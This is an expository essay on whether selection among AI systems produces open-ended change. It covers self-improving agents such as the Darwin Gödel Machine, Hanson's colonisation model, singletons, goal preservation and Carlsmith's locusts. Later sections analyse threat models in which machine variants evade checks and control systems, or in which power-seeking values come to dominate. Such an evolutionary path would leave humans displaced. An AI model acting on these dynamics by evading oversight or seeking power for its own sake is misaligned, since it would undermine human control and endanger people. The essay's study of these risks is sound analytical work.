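For its physics, the text cites a fluctuation theorem closely related to England's work on self-replication. Like England's dissipative adaptation, the theorem is limited because it does not rank different futures by how much energy they dissipate.

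If thermodynamics simply favoured dissipation, it also wouldn't favour intelligent systems over simpler objects that dissipate as much energy. A black sheet in orbit turns as much sunlight into heat as a satellite carrying computer chips, provided it has the same area and absorbs the same light. On the ground, sunlight that misses a solar panel mostly becomes heat anyway.

Lotka's argument from selection, which a defender of e/acc can fall back on, applies only if systems that get more energy also make more copies. Today people decide how many copies of a model run. Under Lotka's argument, selection can also favor systems that use energy more efficiently. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total consumption still rose because people used AI more and for more demanding tasks. This growth was a consequence of buyers wanting cheaper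 and more capable systems.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised e/acc on other grounds in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares its enthusiasm for technology but argues that the direction of progress matters as well as the speed, and that people have to choose that direction deliberately. His objection would stand even if the physics were right, because a process can be probable and still be bad. The FCC's notice on SpaceX's application cites the source of the movement's measure of progress, a 1964 paper in which Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they use.

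### When AI diversity would increase energy capture

In the example of specialists and generalists, diversity raised energy capture because no type could use both gradients well. For AI, energy would also have to be the scarce input. Let $C$ be the power that the available chips can use, $G$ the power available to ordinary data centres, and $O$ the extra power that only a different design can reach, such as sunlight in orbit. Total use is then

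$$\min(C,\;G+O).$$

If there are enough chips to use 150 GW and power sources on the ground can supply 100 GW, a design that can use another 100 GW in orbit raises the total power used from 100 GW to 150 GW. If there are only enough chips to use 90 GW, the design adds nothing. The IEA reports shortages of both chips and grid connections, so the gain from orbit would depend on which shortage eases first.

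Even if orbit adds energy, perhaps only the hardware would diversify. A panel that holds solar cells, chips and a radiator works well in space but badly indoors, so hardware faces a trade-off. But the same weights can run on both kinds of hardware, as Gemma 4 already has. Models would diversify too only if a model suited to orbit, perhaps because it fits on one satellite or tolerates flipped bits, did worse on the ground than the models already there. Google's radiation tests suggest that flipped bits, at least, would put little selection pressure on models that are running but not being trained.

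The energy would also have to go toward making more copies of the type that captured it. A cell that finds a new food uses it to grow and divide. A model that runs on satellites earns money for its operator, who can spend it on more satellites running the same model or on a general-purpose model in Texas. If the operator spends it on the general-purpose model, the satellite model stays rare, however much sunlight it uses.

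## When does selection produce open-ended change?

Selection produces open-ended change only if a population never runs out of useful variants, and nobody knows what guarantees this. Life has kept producing new forms for almost four billion years. Artificial systems usually level off because they run out of things to reward or one design takes over. Researchers have proposed conditions that might prevent this, but several systems have met at least one and still levelled off.

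### Change, adaptation, novelty and complexity

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new adaptive forms. A population can keep changing without doing this. In Taylor and Jonker's game with three strategies, the strategies' shares can cycle forever, but the population only returns to mixtures it has had before. Genes can also keep changing through mutations that don't affect fitness and so aren't adaptive.

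Open-ended change requires both adaptation and novelty, but not growing complexity. Adaptation can continue without much novelty, for example if a bacterium keeps getting slightly faster at eating the same sugar. New adaptive forms can be simpler than the old ones, as Spiegelman's RNA was. Complexity can also grow without adaptation, as when a genome accumulates DNA that does nothing.

### Evolutionary activity

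In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure adaptive novelty. They reasoned that useless types tend to disappear quickly, so a type that lasts is probably good for something. In a simple version of their measure, the activity $a_i(t)$ of type $i$ is the number of generations it has existed by time $t$. If $D(t)$ types are present, their mean activity is

$$\bar A(t)=\frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t).$$

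Some types last by luck, so Bedau and Packard's method compares the population with a "neutral shadow", a simulated population in which the same number of births, deaths and mutations happen at the same times, but to randomly chosen individuals. Suppose three genotypes have lasted 100, 40 and 5 generations. If almost nothing in the shadow lasts more than 30 generations, the first two probably owe their survival to selection.

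Evolution counts as unbounded on this measure if new types keep passing the threshold and total activity keeps growing. In 1998 Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder found this pattern in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds they tested. Alastair Channon later reported that his own artificial world, Geb, passed the test.

A useless gene can survive because it sits next to a useful one, so persistence is an imperfect sign of usefulness. The result also depends on whether researchers count genes, genotypes or species. A slightly faster enzyme and the first eye could add the same amount of activity, so a system might pass the test by producing endless small variations on one design.

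### Novelty that an observer can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as organisms, designs or strategies. Let $L(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The series is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later item $T'$ that is harder to predict:

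$$L(t,T')>L(t,T).$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always helps, so that $L(t',T)<L(t,T)$ whenever $t<t'<T$. An open-ended system has to be both.

A television showing random static fails this test because the observer gradually learns how often each shade of grey appears, and after that nothing new happens. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the observer keeps seeing new things, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one, so this system isn't open-ended either.

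The definition covers systems that don't evolve, and it does not require adaptation. Suppose a trait goes up or down by one unit each generation, depending on a coin toss. The best forecast of its future value is its present value, and the expected squared error is

$$L(t,T)=T-t.$$

This error grows as the observer looks further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more, so pure chance meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose an error measure that reflects what is interesting, and an observer with no interest in this trait would choose a different one. But then what counts as open-ended depends largely on the choice of error measure.

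Whether change counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in them.

### Lenski's long-term experiment

In February 1988, Richard Lenski began the longest-running test of whether adaptation runs out, with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks containing a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The experiment has passed 80,000 generations. The researchers freeze samples at regular intervals, so they can revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants.

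In these competitions, relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. One approaches a ceiling. The other is a power law,

$$w(t)=(1+bt)^a,$$

which slows down but never stops rising. The power law fitted better, and when the researchers fitted both curves to early data alone, it also predicted later fitness better.

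Setting $a=0.094$ and $b=0.0056$ roughly reproduces their results. Fitness then reaches 1.27 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. Fitness rises more in the first 2,000 generations than in the last 40,000, but late in the experiment, doubling the number of generations still raises it by about 7%.

Fitness must have a ceiling, because bacteria can't divide infinitely fast, but it could be very far away. Wiser and colleagues calculated that fitness would reach about 4.7 after 2.5 billion generations, or roughly a million years. The bacteria could reach that level by dividing every 23 minutes and starting without a delay each day, and *E. coli* already divides that fast in richer food. So a population can keep adapting for a very long time in an environment that nobody changes. The bacteria in the experiment adapted without growing more complex in any obvious way,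 and by generation 50,000 their genomes were about 1% shorter on average.

One population also evolved a new ability after about 31,000 generations. Some of its bacteria began to feed on the citrate in their flask, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present, and the population grew several times larger. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then revived frozen ancestors to see whether the ability would evolve again. It did so only in some bacteria from after the first 15,000 generations, apparently because an earlier mutation had made the change more likely.

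The key change was a duplication that placed a copy of an existing gene next to a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present, so the novelty came from rearranging existing DNA. The long wait was partly due to the experimental conditions, since in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for them directly. Citrate use is good evidence that a population can find a new way of living after tens of thousands of generations, but it arose in only one of 12 populations and doesn't show that such discoveries would continue indefinitely.

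### Why artificial systems stall

Many artificial systems stop producing new adaptations because their designers built in a limited number of problems. In Avida, for example, a program that could perform all nine logic functions gained nothing by evolving another. A larger set of problems delays this limit. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before novelty began to level off, and both a larger neural network and more tasks improved the results.

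Selection can also stop producing improvements because the best design so far displaces alternatives that might have led further. If no single change improves that design, selection cannot move past it, even if a much better design is a few changes away. In Avida, the evolution of the EQU function depended on a mutation that halved fitness, and such a mutation is unlikely to survive in a population that keeps only its best member.

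Artificial systems are also tiny. Lenski's Avida populations had 3,600 programs each, while the earth has about $10^{30}$ bacteria and similar microbes. Some well-designed systems might therefore have stalled only because they were too small or ran too briefly. This is hard to test, but the AdA result shows that size matters and that increasing it does not remove the limit.

### Proposed conditions

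In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions as necessary for open-ended evolution:

- Individuals must meet a minimal standard before they can reproduce.
- The evolving population must create new ways to meet that standard.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with their world.
- The way the system encodes individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

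Soros and Stanley built an artificial world called Chromaria to test these conditions. Its creatures are moving patches of colour, and a creature can reproduce only if it settles in a place whose colours resemble its own. It then becomes part of the landscape, so its colours give later creatures new places to settle. Soros and Stanley reported that evolution did worse when they broke the conditions. This shows that the conditions mattered in Chromaria, but we can't conclude from one world built around them that they are necessary everywhere.

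A minimal standard preserves variety that a contest for the highest score would remove. With a standard of 50, designs that score 55, 70 and 90 can all leave successors, but if only the best reproduces, the other two are lost, and one of them may have had the most potential. The standard still has to be high enough to exclude useless designs, which could otherwise fill the population.

The bacteria in Lenski's flask support the idea that populations create new niches. The citrate users released other compounds while taking up citrate, and bacteria that could not use citrate lived partly on these for over 10,000 generations before dying out. Oxygen released by photosynthesis had a much larger effect of the same kind. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, point out that although species change the conditions under which they evolve, nothing ensures that the changes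 help later adaptation. An ecosystem can also become more fragile as its members evolve.

An unlimited space of possible designs is not enough to produce open-ended change. SUBLEQ never produced a replicator from a random start, and Avida rewarded programs for only nine functions, though they could have computed far more.

Coevolution supplies new problems automatically, because each improvement by one type changes what the others face. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised human experts. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended, though only within Go. But coevolving populations can also cycle through the same strategies, as the warriors in Core War often did when they faced only the latest champion.

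POET, a system from 2019, combined coevolution with preserved diversity. It paired simulated walkers with obstacle courses, made small changes to the courses, and periodically moved walkers from one course to another. Some walkers mastered courses that could not be solved by training on them directly, because the walkers had learned useful skills on other courses. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings can produce.

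Finally, the process that produces variation can itself evolve. Six of Lenski's 12 populations acquired much higher mutation rates within 50,000 generations. Higher mutation rates produce more variants but not better ones. Watson and colleagues consider how the variants could also improve. If left and right legs have always needed to be the same length, selection can favour a pattern of development that links them. A later mutation for longer legs then lengthens both, even if the population has never needed legs of that length.

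Selection can't adapt a population in advance to an environment that has nothing in common with past ones. When the new environment does have something in common with them, Watson and colleagues compare evolution to learning, in which a system that has picked up the structure of old examples can handle new ones. Biologists still dispute whether this makes evolution better at adapting over long periods.

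### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known attempt to build these ideas into AI systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is designed to improve programming agents (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

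The system starts with one agent, a language model with two simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, however low its score. This entry rule works like Soros and Stanley's minimal standard, and about half of the new agents passed it.

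The best agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added features such as more precise editing tools and a step that compares several attempted solutions. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a smaller set of tasks.

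| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modify the best agent in the archive | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change damaged everything that followed. But most of the archive's benefit came from returning to the best agent, which accounts for about 17 of the 27 SWE-bench points between the second and last rows. Allowing weaker agents to have offspring added the other 10, which is still a substantial gain. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

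The improvements transferred unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, while the first agent scored 19.0%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only a little over one point on Polyglot when Zhang and colleagues replaced its model with either of two Claude models. Some of the system's discoveries may therefore be workarounds for a particular model's weaknesses.

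### Later self-improving agents

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025, an agent's chance of being chosen for further changes depends on how well its descendants perform, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 50, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 35 of 50. A's family has solved 43% of its tasks and B's 65%, so B is usually the better choice. A family's success rate is an estimate, from actual results, of something like Harris's lineage exponent.

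Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed how the agents produce variation. An agent can compare its own work on several tasks to find a recurring fault. It can also study how an agent from another lineage tackled the same task and adapt that approach to its own code. With a Qwen model whose weights stayed fixed, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The final agent scored 96.9% with a stronger model from DeepSeek.

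Those scores leave little room for further improvement on Polyglot. Once several agents solve every task, they all have the same fitness and selection on the benchmark stops. Liu and colleagues' mathematical argument has a similar limit. They represent an agent as a list of $L$ features, $d$ of which are wrong, and a task succeeds only if $k$ randomly chosen features are all right. The probability of success is then

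$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k.$$

If an agent has 100 features, 20 of them faulty, and each task needs 5, fixing 10 of the faults raises its success rate from 33% to 59%. Liu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, comparing records makes a change more likely to fix a fault. But an agent in this model can do no better than having no faults, so the model describes faster progress towards a fixed goal rather than open-ended change.

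In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that produces the changes was fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite it, which tests the idea that mechanisms of variation should evolve too. They ran each version five times, on tasks that included predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
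|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Fixed procedure for making changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores are medians on tasks the agents had not seen during evolution. The zeros exaggerate the gain in paper review, because the first agent failed by answering in the wrong format. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. A further test gave better evidence that the agents had learned how to improve agents. Procedures that had evolved on these two tasks also produced better agents for grading mathematics, while the original procedure produced almost no improvement there.

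Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, these successors remain in the breeder scenario, because people chose the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. The underlying language models also stayed the same. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would remove one limit. But if the tasks no longer represented anything people wanted, higher scores would not mean more useful agents.

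### Major transitions

Evolution has sometimes opened up new possibilities by creating a new kind of individual. Genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe came to live inside another, forming the complex cell, and single cells formed animals and plants. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events major transitions. In each case, things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. A liver cell, for example, can divide, but it can't leave descendants that outlive the animal.

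Selection can then act on the wholes, provided that they meet Lewontin's conditions. But groups can't evolve the ability to reproduce through selection among groups, because that selection requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the environment can supply the missing properties at first. For example, bacteria in a pond can form mats around separate reeds. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, and when one mat dies, cells from another can start a new mat in its place. The mats reproduce in a rough sense, although no cell has evolved to make them do so.

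An experiment that Rainey describes did the same with mixtures of two bacterial strains, a red one and a faster-growing green one. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 of 60 mixtures that were closest to half red and half green, and started two new mixtures from each, with about 100 cells apiece. After 35 rounds, mixtures of both colours persisted. When the researchers chose the 30 at random instead, green took over everywhere. Selection among groups had overcome selection among cells, but the mixtures depended on the researchers to reproduce. Heredity was also poor, since drawing 100 cells at random typically shifts the share of each colour by about five percentage points.

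### A human and AI individual

Rainey proposes a way that people and AI could form a new individual. Each person would have an AI system that adapts to them, and a law or custom would require people to copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would then inherit both genes and AI from their parents. If some combinations of the two led to more children than others, selection would act on person and AI together. Rainey considers such a transition "imminently realizable" and warns that governments or religious groups could manipulate what children inherit.

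The biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea further with Rainey. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their scenario, in which people would provide energy and reproduction while AI became the centre for information. Hochberg and Rainey point out that AI systems already influence people's choice of partners and careers, and that people increasingly depend on them. These are reasons to expect AI to affect human evolution, but they don't make a person and an AI system one individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) draws the same distinction. An AI system that persists without being passed from parents to children can change which people have more children, but the person and the AI system do not reproduce as a unit.

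The proposal requires heredity that would be hard to maintain. If a company updates everyone's AI at once, it removes differences between families. If each annual update erases a tenth of what makes a family's AI distinctive, only 7% is left after 25 years. People also copy apps and settings from friends. Mitochondria, the descendants of the microbe inside complex cells, normally pass only from mother to child. If an AI system can spread to anyone, helping its owner have children does little to spread it further.

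Selection on families would also be slow. If an inherited AI system raised the number of children by 5%, such families would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to grow from 1% to half of the population. A law could create the pattern of inheritance quickly, as Rainey says, but the combined individual would take far longer to adapt. Today, people can have children without AI, and companies can copy AI without anyone having children, so the combination does not meet Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's definition.

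Rainey's 2026 article also considers businesses, and this version of the proposal avoids some of these problems. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, the owners could copy it to a new company and recruit new people to work with it. If each new company kept 95% of what made its parent unusual, about 81% would be left after four generations, compared with 6% if each kept half, as in Yudkowsky's example. New companies can also appear within months, so the length of a human generation would not limit the pace of selection.

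Rainey expects such companies to select and train people who comply with the AI system's routines. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and the cell's nucleus came to control it. Rainey argues that people could end up in a similar position even though they created AI, because selection on a combined individual does not depend on which part came first. The comparison shows that a partner can lose its independence, but not which partner would. That would depend on who controlled the copying, and a company's owners can still decide whether to start another company.

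## Could selection among AI systems be halted in the long run?

Selection among AI systems could end if a single authority controlled all copying. It could also stop affecting their goals if copying preserved goals exactly, or if systems with different goals all competed in the same way. Any of these conditions could fail, and a failure that is unlikely in any one century can become likely over millions of years. Much of the debate therefore concerns a distant future in which AI systems spread between the stars.

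### Traits that do not pay

In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating everything people care about. In one of his scenarios, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, which do the work better, until nobody conscious is left. In another, minds that do nothing but work outcompete minds that also enjoy themselves. Play, art and humour may have spread among humans partly because they advertise ability to mates and allies, but artificial minds could prove their abilities with less effort, for instance by letting others audit them.

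A small difference in growth rates is enough for selection to continue. Suppose one group of AI systems reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a little on things it values for their own sake and grows by 9%. If they start with equal shares of the population, the second group's share falls to 1% after about 500 years.

The second group has still grown enormously, though. Its falling share harms it only if the first group can take its resources or claims new ones first. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on competition for scarce resources that property rights don't protect. He argued that where such competition exists, the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits selection favors.

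### Hanson's colonists

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how unrestrained competition would affect interstellar colonists. In the model, a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, then launches seeds towards other oases. The first seed to land at an oasis owns it. Colonists' values differ or can mutate, and no authority can enforce a claim to an oasis that nobody has reached.

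Suppose a colony has gathered resources $R$, each seed costs $C$, and $A$ seeds must leave for one to survive the journey. The colony then founds an average of

$$G=\frac{R}{C\,A}$$

new colonies. If it can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, $G$ is 10. But its descendants could then launch earlier or fly further between stops, ending up with fewer colonies but pulling ahead of everyone else. Selection at the frontier favours whichever lineage moves fastest without dying out, and that lineage uses up the whole surplus. In the long run $G$ falls to 1, so a colony that launches a million seeds at the frontier founds only one new colony on average.

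The same pressure strongly favors tougher seeds. If seeds face a constant risk of destruction per light year and only one in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk lets one in a million survive. A colony would therefore benefit from building the tougher seeds even if each took up to a million times as many resources.

Hanson compared the resulting wave of colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In his account, colonists who fall behind the frontier but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations, and they ignore resources that yield returns slowly. He used this to explain how a wave of colonisation could have already passed through a sky that looks empty.

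The model doesn't show that the whole colonised region would end up with frontier values. Hanson admitted that he had not looked closely at slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A wave moving at 90% of the speed of the first would cover about 73% of the volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance, and it could use what the first wave had left. He also left out coordination between colonies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the behaviour of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on larger scales.

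Selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, so they go through many generations. Colonists who travel very long distances in one step go through few, though competition within their civilisation might still push them to use up resources for speed.

### Control by a singleton

A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own control. It could be a world government, a dominant AI system or a set of rules that everyone enforces. Bostrom thought it could allow different ways of life and leave most competition alone, while taxing, subsidising or forbidding particular kinds of reproduction so that systems with valued traits were no longer at a disadvantage.

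Selection can continue inside a singleton. If its departments or AI systems compete for computing power, those that are good at getting it may grow, whether or not they serve the singleton's purposes. To halt selection, a singleton would therefore have to control reproduction among its own parts as well as among outsiders. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommended centralised control over AI reproduction, which would be a smaller version of this.

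A singleton would also have to form early enough, because it may never catch competitors that have already left for other stars. It would then have to last. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving for a million years and almost none of surviving for a billion. A 90% chance of lasting a billion years requires an annual risk of about one in ten billion. A singleton that lasted a million years, which is longer than humans have existed, would only delay selection.

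Halting selection might not be good, even if it were possible. In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Carlsmith stressed the dangers of using central control to do it. People who propose central control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but they might get totalitarian rule or permanent stagnation. Preventing all unwanted competition would also require great foresight, because selection can operate on firms, cultures and ideas as well as on individuals.

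### Preserving goals

In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would make it possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution staffed by AI systems could keep running the same minds, store copies of them in many places and repair damaged copies by comparing them with the rest. If a new version seemed to have drifted, an old copy could examine it and decide whether to restore the original. The institution could keep its goals for as long as it stayed powerful enough to defend itself.

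If an AI system keeps its goals in a separate file, digital error correction can protect that file while the rest of the system learns. In a neural network, however, the same weights may determine both goals and skills, so learning about the world could also change the system's goals. Freezing all the weights would prevent this but would leave the system unable to adapt. Letting the original system judge later versions avoids part of the problem, but the original may not understand the situations they face. In the extreme, an institution might have to ban any reasoning that could change its goals, including progress in philosophy.

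Preserving goals also doesn't stop selection among goals that already differ. In the Price equation, perfect copying makes the transmission term zero but leaves the covariance between goals and fitness unchanged. If 100 lineages start with different goals and each copies its goals perfectly, the fastest-growing lineage still takes over, and no copying errors slow it down. Exact copying can halt the evolution of goals only if all the systems start with the same goals or if their goals don't affect how fast they multiply.

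### Compete first, spend later

Shulman argued for that last condition in 2012, in reply to Hanson's worry about the cosmic commons. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could copy the Locusts' strategy until they had claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start creating happy lives.

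The delay would slow their expansion very little. A probe needs a great deal of stored information to navigate and build things, and an instruction to do something else at the end might add only a billionth to that information. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, and Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow expansion by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, far less than the random variation in such journeys.

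However, the outcome depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the civilisations start ten light years apart and launch at the same time. The Eudaimonians reach a galaxy first only if they start closer to it by more than the distance they fall behind on the way.

| Speed penalty | Distance lost over 10 billion light years | Share of galaxies at that distance that the Eudaimonians reach first |
|---|---|---|
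| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 49.95% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light year | 45% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light years | 0% |

With a speed penalty of one in a billion, the Eudaimonians could still compensate by launching ten years earlier. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, which limits the distance over which selection for speed can act. If there were no such limit, any penalty would eventually be decisive.

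If every civilisation follows the same strategy with equal success, fitness doesn't covary with values, so competition doesn't select among values. Each set of values keeps roughly its initial share. This would be good for human values only if their initial share was large.

Hanson agreed that patient colonists could do this, but noted that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought designers could build self-control into a probe more easily than find it in a human. Another reader objected that colonists might have to use everything they had captured to defend it, and so never get to create happy lives. Shulman replied that they could quickly use the resources for the lives they valued, before an attacker arrived.

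### Carlsmith's locusts

Shulman's argument is an example of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can adopt whatever strategy works for their competitors. Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this assumption from races that leave everyone worse off. If one civilisation wants happy lives and another wants paperclips, both lose when they burn galaxies to overtake each other, so both have a reason to agree to slow down. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn resources to expand.

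Suppose that burning an entire galaxy makes the next stage of expansion 1% faster. Civilisations that want to use the galaxy must either destroy it or fall behind. Over 10 billion light years, 1% is 100 million light years, so a head start of a few years would not help. Shulman's answer still works in part, since nobody needs to burn the last galaxies they reach. If everyone burned every galaxy in the first nine-tenths of the distance, the Eudaimonians would destroy most of what they wanted in order to compete, but about 27% of the galaxies would be left, because the outermost tenth of a sphere's radius contains that share of its volume.

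Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists other ways good values could be a handicap. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, spend resources on protecting fragile humans, or stop to reflect while others keep acting. Some may also use resources to prevent their values from drifting, while their competitors don't care what their successors value. A milder pressure could produce locusts gradually, since agents that start to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it only as a means.

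How much this matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One reader of the talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage, and so that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Defence protects only what someone has already claimed, so it wouldn't prevent a race for unclaimed galaxies.

Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might have some value, because locusts would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and win conflicts, and consciousness might come with intelligence. He still concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least from locust-like values, despite the risks of imposing such limits. Preventing the creation of locusts might need much less control than managing all competition, because locusts would have to arise before they could win.

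### Would machines evolve to suit their hardware?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim. They argue that self-sufficient machines would evolve towards creating the conditions that their hardware needs, whatever goals they began with, and that those conditions would eventually kill us. They call this substrate-needs convergence. We can reconstruct the argument in six steps:

1. Self-sufficient machines must keep repairing and replacing their own parts.
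2. The parts and the programs that run on them vary, because of wear, manufacturing faults, learning and contact with the environment.
3. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more copies of those variants.
4. Such variants become more common, even if no one intended them to.
5. Machines do best in conditions that differ from those humans need. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, for example, and chip production uses toxic chemicals and extreme temperatures.
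6. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that its parts have on the world, so the process continues until the environment suits the machines and not us.

The argument doesn't require any machine to want to harm people, and it would apply to a singleton as well as to competing systems. Critics have answered that error correction can make changes to stored goals almost impossible. Ellen replied that they were assuming error-correcting codes work at levels of a system where they don't. He has a point, because a code that checks a file for errors can't detect whether a factory is slowly poisoning a river.

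Error correction is still a better way to halt selection than this suggests, because selection needs heredity. If a chip wears in a way that happens to help it last, that change is lost with the chip as long as the factory builds every chip from a checked design. Heritable variation would remain in things that later generations do inherit, such as machine tools that make other machine tools, or skills that AI systems learn and pass on. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* suggests that patterns in computer memory could also persist at different rates because of physical properties of the hardware, such as differences in access time. That would be a kind of selection beneath the level of programs, but the proposal is theoretical and was made before any experiments.

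Control does not have to be perfect either. As with deception, a harmful variant spreads only if its advantage outweighs its losses to detection. A variant with a 10% advantage declines if checks catch more than about 9% of its copies per generation. Step 6 is therefore too strong, because a control system can miss most copies of a harmful variant and still prevent it from spreading.

Landry and Ellen could reply that selection would then favour variants that the checks never catch, which is the most persuasive version of their argument. It requires variants that are heritable, spread faster and remain undetectable even after they become common. The last requirement is hard to meet, because a planner with foresight can watch for the results of selection, such as a rising temperature or a growing number of some component, without knowing which variant is responsible. The planner can then shut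 down a factory and rebuild it from stored designs.

Foresight helps only if the machines use it to protect people. Machines indifferent to humans might change the environment deliberately, even without evolution. In a competitive world, checks also put the systems that use them at a disadvantage. If checking takes 2% of a system's resources, systems that skip it can grow from 1% to half of the population in about 230 generations. The argument is therefore more convincing for many competing populations than for a well-designed singleton.

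Landry and Ellen also don't establish how long convergence would take. Critics have suggested that it may be inevitable but too slow to matter. Nobody has measured how often relevant variants arise, so the argument describes a way control could fail but doesn't show that control must fail within any particular period.

### Self-replicating space probes

A self-replicating probe would travel to another star, build copies of itself from local materials and send them onwards. Such probes could explore the whole galaxy in much less time than the earth has existed, so it is puzzling that we have seen none. One proposed explanation is that copying errors eventually turn some probes into predators that consume the others. In Cosmos' *Are self-replicating extraterrestrial spy probes eating each other?*, the astronomer Duncan Forgan said that mutations would pass from generation to generation with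 unintended consequences.

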